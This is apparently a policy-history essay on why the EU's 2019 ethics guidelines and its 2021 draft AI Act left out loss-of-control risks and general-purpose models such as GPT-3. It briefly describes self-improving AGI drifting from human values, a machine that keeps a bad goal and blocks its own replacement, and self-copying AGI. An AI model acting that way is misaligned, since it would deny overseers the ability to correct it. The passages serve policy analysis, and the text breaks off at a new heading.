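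In Section 5.5, the group first conceded that all current AI is "domain-specific" and depends on skilled people to specify its targets. It added that some future developments might be very unlikely but still do very great harm, so it was sensible to keep them in mind. The group gave three examples and explained each in a footnote.

The first was artificial consciousness. If machines could have experiences, they might suffer in large numbers, and people might owe them rights. The group said that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were openly trying to build conscious machines. The second was the artificial moral agent, a system that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them. It could be hard to hold a human responsible for what such a system does. Both reflect Metzinger's long-standing interests.

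The third example was AGI that improves itself without supervision by building a more powerful successor, which may then build another. The group warned that such a system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that the original values survived each redesign. Häggström had worried about nearly the reverse, that a machine would keep a bad goal and prevent people from replacing it, but in both cases the designers could no longer correct the system.

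The group proposed investing resources in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks, and wrote that research on self-improving AGI should follow safety conditions. The guidelines were voluntary, so section 5.5 would not have bound any company even if it had survived intact. The group also tied large-scale danger to AGI and other technologies that seemed very distant. It could have included less exotic routes to catastrophe, such as a capable but limited model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Members who found AGI implausible would have found that case harder to dismiss.

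The Commission published the draft, which its staff had helped to prepare, with a disclaimer that it did not endorse the document. More than two years before they proposed the AI Act, officials had a paper from their own advisers explaining how advanced AI could behave in ways its designers did not intend.

### What changed by April 2019

In the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, the group kept longer-term concerns as one of the five critical concerns, but cut the discussion of them to a few general sentences and moved AGI into a footnote.

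| Point | Draft of December 2018 | Final text of April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, named in the main text | A longer list that includes AGI and superintelligence, in a footnote only |
| How AI could cause the harm | A footnote on each example, including the loss of alignment in AGI | No explanation |
| Likelihood and severity | Perhaps very unlikely, with potentially very great harm | Uncertain, with high impact |
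| The members' disagreement | No agreement on how serious the concerns are | Some regard the examples as long-term concerns, many as unrealistic |
| What to do | Keep the risks in view and pay for research to reduce uncertainty | Take the risks into account and reassess them regularly |

The main text of the final version still contained the argument that unlikely events with a high impact deserve attention, and it kept a recommendation for regular assessment, though the group assigned the task to nobody. Klöver and Fanta therefore overstated the cuts when they wrote that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote was left. But the final version did leave out the explanation of how self-improving AGI could come to act against human values, as well as the proposal to pay for research. Officials who read only that version would have learned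 what the long-term concerns were only from the footnote, where they would also have read that many of the experts did not believe in them.

Three of the expert group's other critical concerns, citizen scoring, identification without consent and AI that poses as a human, led to bans or duties in the 2021 draft. The draft did not cover autonomous weapons because they are military AI. The longer-term concerns were the only civilian item on the group's list that did not lead to a rule.

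### Who objected, and why

In *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the final guidelines came out, Metzinger called them short-sighted and complained that they ignored long-term risks, but he also considered them the best in the world on their subject. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had been responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Besides autonomous weapons and citizen scoring, their list included, in principle, the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control. If the group had adopted that red line, it would have advised the Commission to prohibit a form of loss of control. Metzinger blamed industry representatives above all for the removal of the term "red lines".

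Industry does not seem to have played the same part in the dispute over section 5.5. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics on the group, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. Their article draws partly on interviews with members, but it does not identify the source for the threat or quote a reply from either academic. The only member it quotes on long-term risk is Metzinger, who was on the losing side. The report is plausible, since the group itself had called the section highly controversial, but it gives only one side's account.

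Klöver and Fanta gave no reasons for Dignum's objection beyond the remark that the concerns "went too far" for some members. Floridi had set out his views earlier in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), where he called true AI "utterly implausible". He accepted that it was logically possible, but thought that nobody knew how to begin building it, partly because people understand so little about their own intelligence. He compared the future of AI to a dark room, where people may panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid walking into the furniture. He thought that worrying about true AI would distract people from existing problems.

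This was a respectable position in early 2019. No one could point to a system close to general intelligence. The group had a few months to write voluntary guidelines for companies, and a passage on conscious machines could have made it easier for companies to dismiss the rest. Meanwhile, some uses of facial recognition and scoring were already harming people.

The two sides were closer on the facts than the quarrel suggests. Metzinger conceded that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely, but argued that a small chance of an enormous harm can still justify some precaution. The usual way to argue this is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size, but the group had written in the draft that science could not calculate the probability of such rare events. Floridi could therefore object that any figure would be invented. The draft largely avoided this problem by proposing research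 into the uncertainty itself, which makes sense unless the danger is so implausible that even cheap research would be a waste. Floridi explains in his essay why he thought AGI implausible, but his reasons don't show that a modest research budget would be wasted.

### Narrow AI and merged principles

The argument over section 5.5 was partly about which futures were realistic. The expert group had published a paper on the definition of AI alongside the draft, and updated it in April 2019. The paper defined general AI as a system that can perform most activities humans can do, and narrow AI as a system that can perform one or a few specific tasks. It classed all AI systems then in use as narrow. General AI would require advances in common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and machines' ability to define their own purpose.

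This was a reasonable description of products on the market in 2018, but the two definitions left a wide gap. GPT-3 could do far more than a few specific tasks but far less than most of what people can do, and it had no purposes of its own. A policymaker using the group's definitions would have had to call it narrow, even though regulators could not list its tasks as they could a narrow system's, or else class it with AGI, which many experts considered unrealistic. The gap was already becoming visible in February 2019, two months before the final guidelines, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an earlier model that could attempt translation, summaries and answers to questions without specific training for them.

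The definitions connect the two omissions in EU policy. If every existing AI system is narrow, a law can classify systems by their tasks and does not need a category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers can also put off addressing loss of control until general AI exists, if only general AI poses that danger.

A different part of the warnings disappeared when the expert group chose its ethical principles. The group wanted to build on existing lists rather than write another, so it turned to AI4People, a project in which Floridi, Dignum and other researchers had condensed six earlier lists into five principles in 2018. The principles were to do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair, and be open about how a system works and who is accountable for it.

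One of the six lists, the Asilomar AI principles, calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, as well as planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Its "capability caution" principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

The AI4People researchers kept some of this. Under the principle of doing no harm, they mentioned the dangers of an arms race and of self-improving AI, and they included "capability caution" in the principle's heading. So Floridi and Dignum had put their names to a text that included these warnings, whatever they later thought of section 5.5.

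The principle lost more of its content when the expert group rewrote it for its own draft. In that version, doing no harm meant protecting people's dignity, privacy, safety and security, and avoiding discrimination and manipulation. The harms could be "physical, psychological, financial or social". The group asked for particular attention to children, minorities and other vulnerable people, and it extended the principle to political polarisation and the environment. It mentioned catastrophe, self-improvement and capability caution only in section 5.5, where members could remove them without changing the principles.

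This could have happened without anyone intending it. The group valued "convergence", and merging several lists naturally favours the principles most of them share. Privacy and fairness appear in nearly every list of AI principles, while the most specific warnings about catastrophe came from Asilomar. "Do no harm" is broad enough to include the end of civilisation, but readers will interpret it mainly by the examples given with it.

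### After the guidelines

By 2019 the Parliament's own researchers were also keeping the distant future apart from practical policy. Philip Boucher wrote in his introduction to the 2018 report that no single discipline had a monopoly on wisdom and that the debate should stay open. A year later, in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted tools for diagnosing cancer early, which already existed, with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". He thought all kinds of AI were worth discussing, as long as people made clear which kind they meant. Metzinger had made a similar distinction in 2017 but concluded that governments should prepare for both.

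The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) said that AGI was not possible with current technology. That may well have been true, but it gave MEPs little information about models, such as GPT-3, that were becoming more general without reaching AGI.

Loss of control returned to EU policy, notably in the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and members of the Parliament now discuss it openly. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, reports in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* that Brando Benifei was among those who did so in early 2026, calling loss of control a real threat. Benifei had been one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.

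## Who warned about general-purpose models before the autumn of 2021, and what did they ask for?

In June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and Valencia warned the Commission that its way of classifying AI would work poorly for systems with many uses. The Cambridge and Valencia researchers repeated the warning in the summer of 2021, after reading the draft. They supported the Commission's general approach and mostly asked for modest changes. Several of the people who replied worked at institutes that study threats to human survival, but they asked for very little on loss of control.

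### Models and policy, 2019 to 2021

| Date | AI models | EU policy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | |
| April 2019 | | The expert group publishes its final ethics guidelines |
| February 2020 | | The Commission publishes the White Paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 | |
| June 2020 | OpenAI begins to offer GPT-3 to other companies | The consultation on the White Paper closes |
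| April 2021 | | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2021 | Stanford researchers publish their report on foundation models | The feedback period on the draft Act closes |

In 2019, an official who followed AI research could have known that a single language model could attempt several tasks. GPT-2 did most of them badly, so it was reasonable to see it as a laboratory result. But OpenAI withheld the full version for most of that year because it feared misuse, which suggested that a model could be risky before anyone built a product from it.

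When the White Paper came out, Google was already using BERT in its search engine. Pre-trained models had reached the market, but developers generally still trained them further for each task, so the result looked like an ordinary product with one purpose.

GPT-3 could take on a new task without further training. The journalist Samuel Stolton reported that the consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020. That was less than three weeks after OpenAI presented the model, so few respondents can have studied it. The Commission had much longer, since its proposal did not come out until April 2021. In March 2021, OpenAI announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, so by then an official could have known that many firms were building products on a model whose developer had not chosen how those products would use it.

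*General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the gap in the draft to the White Paper, which reflected earlier academic debates and focused on one kind of automated system. But some respondents told the Commission about the problem early in its work on the draft.

More than a hundred researchers published the Stanford report in mid-August 2021, days after the feedback period ended and too late for respondents to use it. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and warned that everything built on such a model could inherit its defects. Until then, critics had no common name for what worried them. They wrote of "multi-purpose AI components", "multi-sector AI applications" and "general purpose systems", and an official sorting through the comments could easily have missed that these were much the same thing.

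### Replies to the White Paper

One of the earliest warnings is in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The White Paper's test required both a risky sector and a risky use. The centre, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought this suitable for narrow applications within one sector, but less suitable for cybersecurity software, which many sectors use, or for personal assistants with general capabilities. It wrote that such systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny", although they posed more risks than an application in a single sector, and asked the Commission to clarify how it would assess them.

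In a footnote, the centre conceded that such systems were not necessarily common yet, but named GPT-3, AlphaZero and Agent57 as signs that AI was becoming more general. GPT-3 was a single trained model with many uses. AlphaZero, which had learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and Agent57, which had learned 57 Atari video games, were general in a different sense. Their developer, Google's AI company DeepMind, used one learning method for many games but trained a separate network for each, so every finished program had one purpose.

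The centre also raised catastrophic risk directly. The White Paper had described high-risk sectors as those where significant risks "can be expected to occur", which could miss catastrophes because they are usually unlikely. The centre wanted the Commission to define risk by both a harm's likelihood and its severity. For instance, nobody would expect an accident with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, but if it would kill 50,000 people, that is an average of five deaths a year. The centre's own example was AI in a nuclear power plant. The Commission wrote both severity and probability into Article 7 of the draft Act, but only for new uses within the Act's eight areas.

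The centre also worried about interactions between AI systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly cut the value of American stocks by about a trillion dollars. Prices recovered quickly, partly because of rules that halt trading automatically, but the centre warned that a similar failure in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible. It wanted developers to test such systems in realistic conditions. In all these cases the danger comes from where people install AI. The centre did not connect catastrophe with the general systems it discussed on the next page, and it mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, in the title of a work it cited.

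Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, most of whom worked in Cambridge or Valencia, were more specific about who should have duties. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), they noted that firms increasingly built applications from multi-purpose components supplied by other companies. The Commission could make the application's provider solely responsible, and require only that a supplier's terms of sale not prevent the provider from complying. The researchers called this "clearly insufficient" because the component might be the part that needs testing. They wanted suppliers to meet the same requirements as providers.

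The Commission ended up close to the solution they had rejected, except that it did not even regulate the suppliers' terms of sale.

The draft Act came closer to meeting another request from Belfield and colleagues, who wanted developers to record the computing power they used to build and test high-risk systems. It required providers to include this information in the systems' technical documentation. Belfield and colleagues considered computing power as important to AI progress as data and better algorithms. An auditor could also compare the recorded figure with a company's total computing power to find work the company had not reported.

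In its *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020), the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that had organised the Asilomar conference, warned at length about products that keep learning after sale. One example is an office cleaning robot that adapts to each customer's building, so that the robots come to differ and the manufacturer knows less and less about each. The institute wanted regulators to reassess such products periodically, but admitted that these products were not yet common. GPT-3 was not such a product, because its parameters stayed the same while customers used it.

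The institute also advised the Commission to focus on the specific use of a system and to take a broad view of which sectors might be risky. This was sensible criticism of the sector test, since an unsafe system can do harm in any sector. But the advice also supported classifying systems by use, an approach the institute criticised a year later.

The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), published on the day the consultation closed, came closer to the problem. More than a hundred people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Olle Häggström, who had defended the idea of superintelligence at the Parliament's workshop in 2017. They wrote that future systems would be "more capable, more flexible, more general", and that laws can remain in force long after their intended lifespan. They therefore asked the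 Commission to legislate for the forms AI was likely to take as well as its present one. They did not explain how a law could do this or mention catastrophe or loss of control.

More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), so officials could easily have overlooked these warnings. The Oxford centre named GPT-3 only in a footnote, and Belfield and colleagues put their paragraph on suppliers at the end of a long list of requirements. Their support for the rest of the White Paper may also have reassured officials. The centre called the two-part test reasonable, and Belfield and colleagues' key recommendation was to keep the framework and not weaken it.

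### The Commission's impact assessment

In April 2021 the European Commission published the draft Act with an impact assessment, which explained why it wanted a law and which alternatives it had considered. The assessment described AI as "an emerging general-purpose technology", and the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) used almost the same words. Economists use this phrase for technologies such as electricity, which change many industries at once. The Commission saw AI in much the same way, as a family of techniques from which companies make applications for particular uses. It did not consider that a single product, such as a general-purpose model, might have as many uses as the technology itself.

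In its chapter on the technology, the European Commission distinguished programs that follow rules written by programmers from programs that learn from data. It noted that most AI systems still followed rules, and that learning systems often need large datasets and a lot of computing power. It did not describe pre-training there, or the possibility that one company trains a model and many others adapt it.

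The next chapter includes a survey of how European businesses used AI. Thirteen per cent used it to optimise processes or equipment, the same share to detect anomalies, and 10 per cent to process language. The survey had no category for a model that does several of these things. Its results make the Commission's view easier to understand, since European businesses were mostly using AI for particular jobs. But a survey of current use is a poor guide to how a model will be used when other companies have only just begun to build on it.

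The Commission also wrote that AI combined with robotics was gaining the potential for tasks "far beyond human capacity", though it mentioned this among the benefits. It recognised that a developer or operator might deliberately use AI to disable human control altogether, but it did not discuss there how a system might escape control against its developer's wishes. The five policy options it compared, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, were about applications.

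### Feedback on the draft Act

The Commission received 304 submissions on the draft by the deadline of 6 August 2021, according to the legal site JD Supra. The submission from Cambridge and Valencia and the one from the Future of Life Institute both mentioned GPT-3 by name, but two submissions are too few to show how common the concern was.

Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), a group that included five of the six researchers behind the 2020 reply from Cambridge and Valencia, wrote *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. They gave GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as examples of increasingly general systems. MuZero learned games without knowing the rules in advance. They found it unclear who had to meet the requirements when a company trained a general language model further to make decisions in law or healthcare, that company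 or the model's developer. They feared loopholes, and urged the Commission to consider how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before these systems became more dominant in the market.

The draft was less ambiguous than the researchers thought, because a company that sold the adapted model under its own name was the provider. They also asked for less than in 2020, when they had wanted suppliers of multi-purpose components to meet the requirements themselves. This time they asked the Commission to consider the matter and wrote about regulating the uses of general systems.

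Their proposal for Article 7 could have changed more. They wanted to delete the condition that confined new high-risk uses to the eight existing areas, and to let the Commission add systems that posed a substantial risk of societal harm. One of their examples was a digital assistant that promotes certain products or ideologies. Its effect on each user might be too small to detect, but across a population it could alter markets and democracies.

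Clarke and colleagues' proposal might have become a way to regulate models like GPT-3, although they did not present it as one. Without the condition on areas, the Commission could arguably have added a general-purpose system that had no stated purpose. With societal harm as a ground, it also would not have needed to show a risk to any particular person's health or rights.

The same researchers doubted that the Commission would update its lists often enough unless the law required it to, since arms control bodies have struggled to keep their own lists current. They asked for fixed revision dates and for the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national regulators, to have the power to propose changes.

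The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, attacked classification by purpose more directly. Two sets of reading notes on a Utrecht digital ethics website quote from it. According to one of them, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, the first of the paper's three main recommendations was to take account of the "full (and future) risks of AI". The institute pointed out that GPT-3 often wrote sentences linking Muslims with bombs and murder. Such a bias could appear in applications that were not on the Commission's list.

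In a passage quoted in *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, the Future of Life Institute predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". It therefore wanted a system to be assessed on all its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of classified by a few stated purposes. The institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) gives a simpler example. The draft would regulate an AI system that assesses students' performance, but would not address biased recommendations that the same system makes in teaching materials.

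Under this proposal, OpenAI could not have avoided an assessment by leaving GPT-3's purpose unspecified. A full assessment would have been difficult because, as *Brakel2021FLIPosition* objects, the possible misuses of such a system are endless. But OpenAI could have tested the model for known faults, including the prejudice in the institute's example, without listing every use.

The institute also wanted the AI Board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions" (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*). That would have made the law much quicker to adapt, but it would have taken decisions about its scope away from the Parliament and the national governments, who were unlikely to agree.

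### Societal harm instead of loss of control

Clarke and colleagues welcomed the risk-based approach and asked for no rule on loss of control or human extinction, although some of them worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They based their arguments on societal harm and the need for a law that keeps up with technology. They came closest to addressing loss of control in their comments on Article 15, which concerned accuracy and robustness. They suggested adding a reference to "alignment", the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and an example of a mechanism that stops a system when its inputs or outputs leave a safe range. Both additions would have applied only to high-risk systems. A year earlier, Belfield and colleagues had mentioned advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control, but as one item in a long list of concerns.

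In a 2021 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute listed its top recommendations as a ban on harmful manipulation, attention to social impact and a complete risk assessment, but did not mention loss of control among them. The same newsletter announced a $25 million grant programme on existential risks, which the institute defined as events that could permanently destroy civilisation or cause human extinction. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the institute had developed its position with researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which works on keeping AI under human control. The institute therefore knew about the risk of losing control of AI when it left it off the list.

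In 2020 the Future of Life Institute had been slightly more direct. It wanted more than two levels of risk, with a top level for AI so dangerous that the EU should ban it. In one sentence of a long submission, it wrote that "a lack of human control" over future systems might one day require such a ban. The bans in the draft Act did not cover lack of human control.

The Future of Life Institute wrote more openly about AGI to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that was testing a survey for classifying AI systems. The undated *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* describes how the institute filled in the survey for GPT-3 in the hands of a political consultancy that wanted to discourage certain people from voting, and for an imaginary open-source AGI more intelligent than the average human. The institute found that a dangerous AGI could be classified as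 low risk because the survey was designed for narrow AI. It recommended adding questions about the system itself, such as whether it can perform many tasks or copy itself. The same criticism would have applied to the draft AI Act.

The researchers may have left out loss of control for tactical reasons. Two years earlier, the Commission's expert group had nearly split over long-term risks, and in 2020 both the institute and the Cambridge and Valencia group were worried that the Commission would weaken its plans. Clarke and colleagues gave a different reason for caution, writing that regulation is not always the best tool for longer-term societal challenges. Their submission contained little that an official could have copied into a rule on loss of control in 2021.

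## Why was risk defined as harm to individuals in specific uses?

When the Commission presented the draft AI Act in April 2021, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the rules addressed "what AI is used for and how it is used", not the technology itself, as Euronews (2021) reported. There are several plausible reasons for this choice. The treaties limited what the EU could regulate, older laws offered a pattern to follow, and many experts thought of AI as a set of narrow tools. There was also plenty of evidence of harm to individuals, companies preferred light rules, and the Commission wanted more people to use AI. Some of these reasons help explain why general-purpose models had no category, while others help more to explain why catastrophic risk was left out.

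The best source is Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting team. In Brave's *The EU's AI Act*, a podcast episode recorded after negotiators had reached a provisional deal, he said that he worked out the structure of the whole law alone at home in about two weeks. Others in the Commission checked the concepts, and he then wrote the draft with a couple of colleagues. One lawyer's view of AI could therefore greatly influence the law. But Mazzini spoke after ChatGPT's release, when critics were asking why the Commission had not foreseen it, so he had a reason to present an oversight as a deliberate choice.

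### The EU's legal powers

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. The draft rested mainly on Article 114, the internal market article. It also relied on Article 16, on data protection, for its limits on police use of biometric identification. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because the predecessor of Article 114 gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law under Article 114 has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition.

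The Commission therefore had a legal reason to write rules for products that cross borders. Mazzini told IESE Insight in 2024 that the Commission wanted one harmonised set of rules for AI-based products and systems across the EU. An obstacle to trade is easier to show for a recruitment tool, whose seller might face different rules in Germany and France, than for a catastrophe that has never happened and that no national parliament has legislated about.

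The EU's powers over security were more limited. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and national governments mostly decide foreign and defence policy by unanimity. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes the resulting exclusion, under which the law would not apply to systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In its impact assessment, the European Commission gave the common foreign and security policy as the reason. The exclusion left autonomous weapons, and some other ways AI could kill many people, outside the draft.

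Governments were uneasy even about the uses that remained in scope. In November 2021, Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to say whether the treaty articles were a sufficient basis for a law that touched on the courts, public security and national security.

None of this explains the treatment of GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to the model across borders, which made it a more natural subject for an internal market law than a tool for examining asylum applications. The military exclusion did not apply to it either, because the Commission wrote in the impact assessment that the law would cover dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The final Act regulates general-purpose models, and the systemic risks of the most advanced ones, under the same two treaty articles. The treaties may have discouraged officials from thinking about security, but did not prevent them from regulating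 a commercial model.

### Product safety and data protection law

Mazzini gave a more direct reason for leaving out models. In the Brave interview, he said the Commission wanted to regulate the final product, not components such as models or data. A manufacturer could get components from anyone, under an open-source licence or not, and would be responsible for the final product. He said that whether a model was open or closed started to matter only when the Parliament proposed rules for foundation models.

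Since 1985 the EU has written broad safety requirements for many types of product and left the technical details to standards. By 2021 more than 20 sectors, including toys, medical devices and electrical appliances, followed a common version of this method. The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that product safety law focuses on the safety of the final product as a whole. To judge that safety, an authority has to know what the product is for. A toy with small parts may be safe for a ten-year-old but choke a baby. Given this approach, it makes sense that the draft AI Act relied heavily on intended purpose, a reliance that *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* criticises.

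Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's negotiations with Benifei, described the same origin in a 2022 CSIS interview, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said that the Commission first looked to its tradition of product safety laws for single sectors, then moved towards one law for all sectors, and that the text became "a bit of a hybrid".

Tudorache also said that a company that only produced code, which someone else still had to train on data and give a purpose, would be "regulation free". The duties would fall on the company that trained the code and chose the purpose. This is a sensible way to treat an untrained program, but it assumes that the same company does the training and chooses the purpose. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and by 2022 had been selling access to it for two years, and often another company chose the purpose.

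The focus on individuals comes more from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the people whose personal data an organisation processes. The organisation that decides the purpose and means of the processing has most of the duties. If the processing poses a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the organisation must assess the impact. Officials therefore already had a law that combined the ideas of purpose, high risk and individual rights.

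The two traditions match the two kinds of risk that the European Commission named in its *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary sheet for the proposal. One kind concerned safety and security, and the other fundamental rights.

The expert group's guidelines also encouraged a focus on individuals. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that the guidelines start from fundamental rights and derive their four ethical principles from the EU Charter and international human rights law. Someone who starts from rights will tend to look for a person whose rights an AI system has violated.

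Tudorache applied this test strictly. He told CSIS that AI should stay unregulated as long as it does not affect "the interests of individuals". When his interviewer asked about software that inspects industrial parts for rust, perhaps in a power plant, Tudorache wanted to exempt it because it uses no personal data and does not affect individuals' interests. He agreed that existing industrial safety rules would still apply. But his test can miss software that is far removed from any individual and could still contribute to a large accident.

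Product law also affected how officials understood the technical dangers. The European Commission's impact assessment listed "negative side effects" among the safety risks of AI, meaning harm that a system may do while carrying out its task if its designers have not set proper limits on it. Its example was an industrial robot that maximises the work rate in a workshop and accidentally injures someone. Häggström had described the same danger to the Parliament on a larger scale, using a machine that maximises paper clips. In discussing such risks, the officials cited a textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control. They knew of the mechanism, but they treated it as a cause of workplace accidents, for which the EU already had laws.

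Still, the EU had other laws to imitate. Its 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it and supply information about its properties. A solvent can end up in paint, glue or cleaning fluid, and the manufacturer has to pass safety information down the supply chain to the firms that use it. The small recruitment software firm would have needed similar information from OpenAI. Existing law therefore explains why the drafters had a purpose-based method at hand, but not why they treated AI more like toys and medical devices than like chemicals.

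### The belief that AI was narrow

One likely reason is that EU policymakers were thinking of AI systems that each did one job. The Commission's expert group had classed all existing AI as narrow, and the Commission added in its impact assessment that most AI systems still followed rules written by programmers. If AI consisted of such systems, a list of specific uses would cover nearly all of it.

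Mazzini's recollections fit this explanation. He told Brave that he is a lawyer, not an engineer, that he began with many misconceptions about AI, and that engineers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre helped him understand it. The Act was not initially meant to regulate technology like ChatGPT, at least not directly. He added that the draft's definition of AI did include generative AI, and that the Commission had preferred to regulate uses rather than write special rules for one type of technology.

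Officials could see that the experts disagreed about long-term danger. Smuha called AGI the "most blatant" example of contradictory opinions in the public consultation on the draft guidelines, and wrote that the members of the expert group were similarly divided. Smuha also expected AI to change society slowly and subtly, less theatrically than in some films. An official who wanted a proposal that most people could support had good reason to leave the subject out.

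Mazzini seems to have had little patience with concern about extreme risks. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Spence reports a conversation with Mazzini after he left the Commission in 2024, in which Mazzini complained that some policymakers had "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks". He did not say which policymakers or when, and he may have been thinking of the 2023 negotiations. The remark is therefore better evidence of his general attitude than of his reasoning in 2021.

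The belief that AI was narrow explains EU policy better before mid-2020 than after. By April 2021 the Commission had received replies that named GPT-3, and it had mentioned pre-trained models in its own draft. Doubts about AGI also did not justify ignoring large-scale harm from simpler systems, such as the trading programs in the flash crash.

### Harms that people could document

The European Commission had a great deal of evidence about harm to individuals. In its impact assessment, it cited reports by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, and examples collected by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups. It also cited legal challenges from several countries. In his conversation with Spence, Mazzini also gave Amazon's failed hiring tool as an example of why recruitment belonged among the high-risk uses. Most of these cases closely match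 an entry in Annex III, the draft's list of high-risk uses.

| Case | What the system did | Closest use in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish lender | Scored loan applicants partly by sex, first language and place of residence | Scoring credit |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Combined government data to flag possible benefit fraud | Deciding on benefits |
| VioGén, Spain | Estimated the risk that a victim of domestic violence would be attacked again | Assessing risks to potential victims of crime |
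| Home Office, United Kingdom | Sorted visa applications partly by nationality | Helping to examine visa applications |
| Amazon | Marked down women's job applications in an experimental tool | Screening job applications |

The Commission could cite these cases when it had to justify each entry on the list. But the match does not prove that the cases produced the list, since officials could have reached much the same one by going through the areas where public bodies and employers have power over people.

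Individual cases also made up for a lack of statistics. The Commission conceded that the risks to fundamental rights were difficult to quantify, but went ahead because the evidence was growing. Nobody could quantify the risk of an AI catastrophe either. But advocates of action on rights could point to a court judgment or a rejected applicant, while those who worried about catastrophe had mostly theory and analogies from other fields.

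The public consultation did little to correct this focus on harm to individuals. According to the impact assessment, 83 per cent of respondents said the possibility of AI endangering safety was an important or very important concern. But "safety" could cover anything from a faulty driverless car to the end of civilisation, so the figure gave officials no reason to treat catastrophe separately.

AlgorithmWatch and EDRi wanted specific practices restricted or banned, and had collected examples to support their case. The few organisations that worried about human extinction asked the Commission for almost nothing on loss of control, so it never had to reject a proposal on the subject.

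The EU does sometimes legislate before anyone can document much harm. Since 2001 it has required an environmental risk assessment before the release of a genetically modified organism, although there was little evidence that such crops had injured people. But many Europeans opposed the technology, and environmental groups campaigned hard against it. Public demand can lead to a strict law even when there are no past victims, but in 2021 hardly anyone in Brussels was demanding a law against AI catastrophes.

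Officials' focus on documented harm does not explain why general-purpose models had no category of their own. GPT-3's prejudice against Muslims was a documented case of discrimination, the kind of harm officials cared about most, but the model had no listed use.

### Industry pressure

Companies that sell AI have an interest in keeping the list of regulated uses short. Two ethicists on the expert group, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, suspected that this had influenced the White Paper. Two months after its publication, they wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the White Paper seemed to single out public services like healthcare and transport for strict treatment and spare private business. They also wondered whether the arms industry had kept autonomous weapons out of the White Paper.

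They called the first a general impression, put the second as a question, and cited no meeting or document for either. They also complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the expert group, whose members learned of its publication from the press. If that is true, the group's many company representatives cannot have shaped the paper directly through their seats, which counts against one form of the theory. Companies still had other ways to reach the Commission.

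The 2021 draft covered private-sector uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. Mazzini told Brave that the Commission had talked at length with industry, and also with civil society and public administrations. In his experience, most companies accepted that some regulation would come and argued about what kind it should be. A Commission official would be unlikely to say that industry had dictated the text, but companies with different products had different interests. A European firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3, for example, would have benefited from a rule that made OpenAI share the work of compliance. Companies lobbied heavily over general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, once there was a proposal to fight. The case that industry influenced the omission of these models before April 2021 rests mostly on suspicion.

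### Proportionality and the wish for more AI

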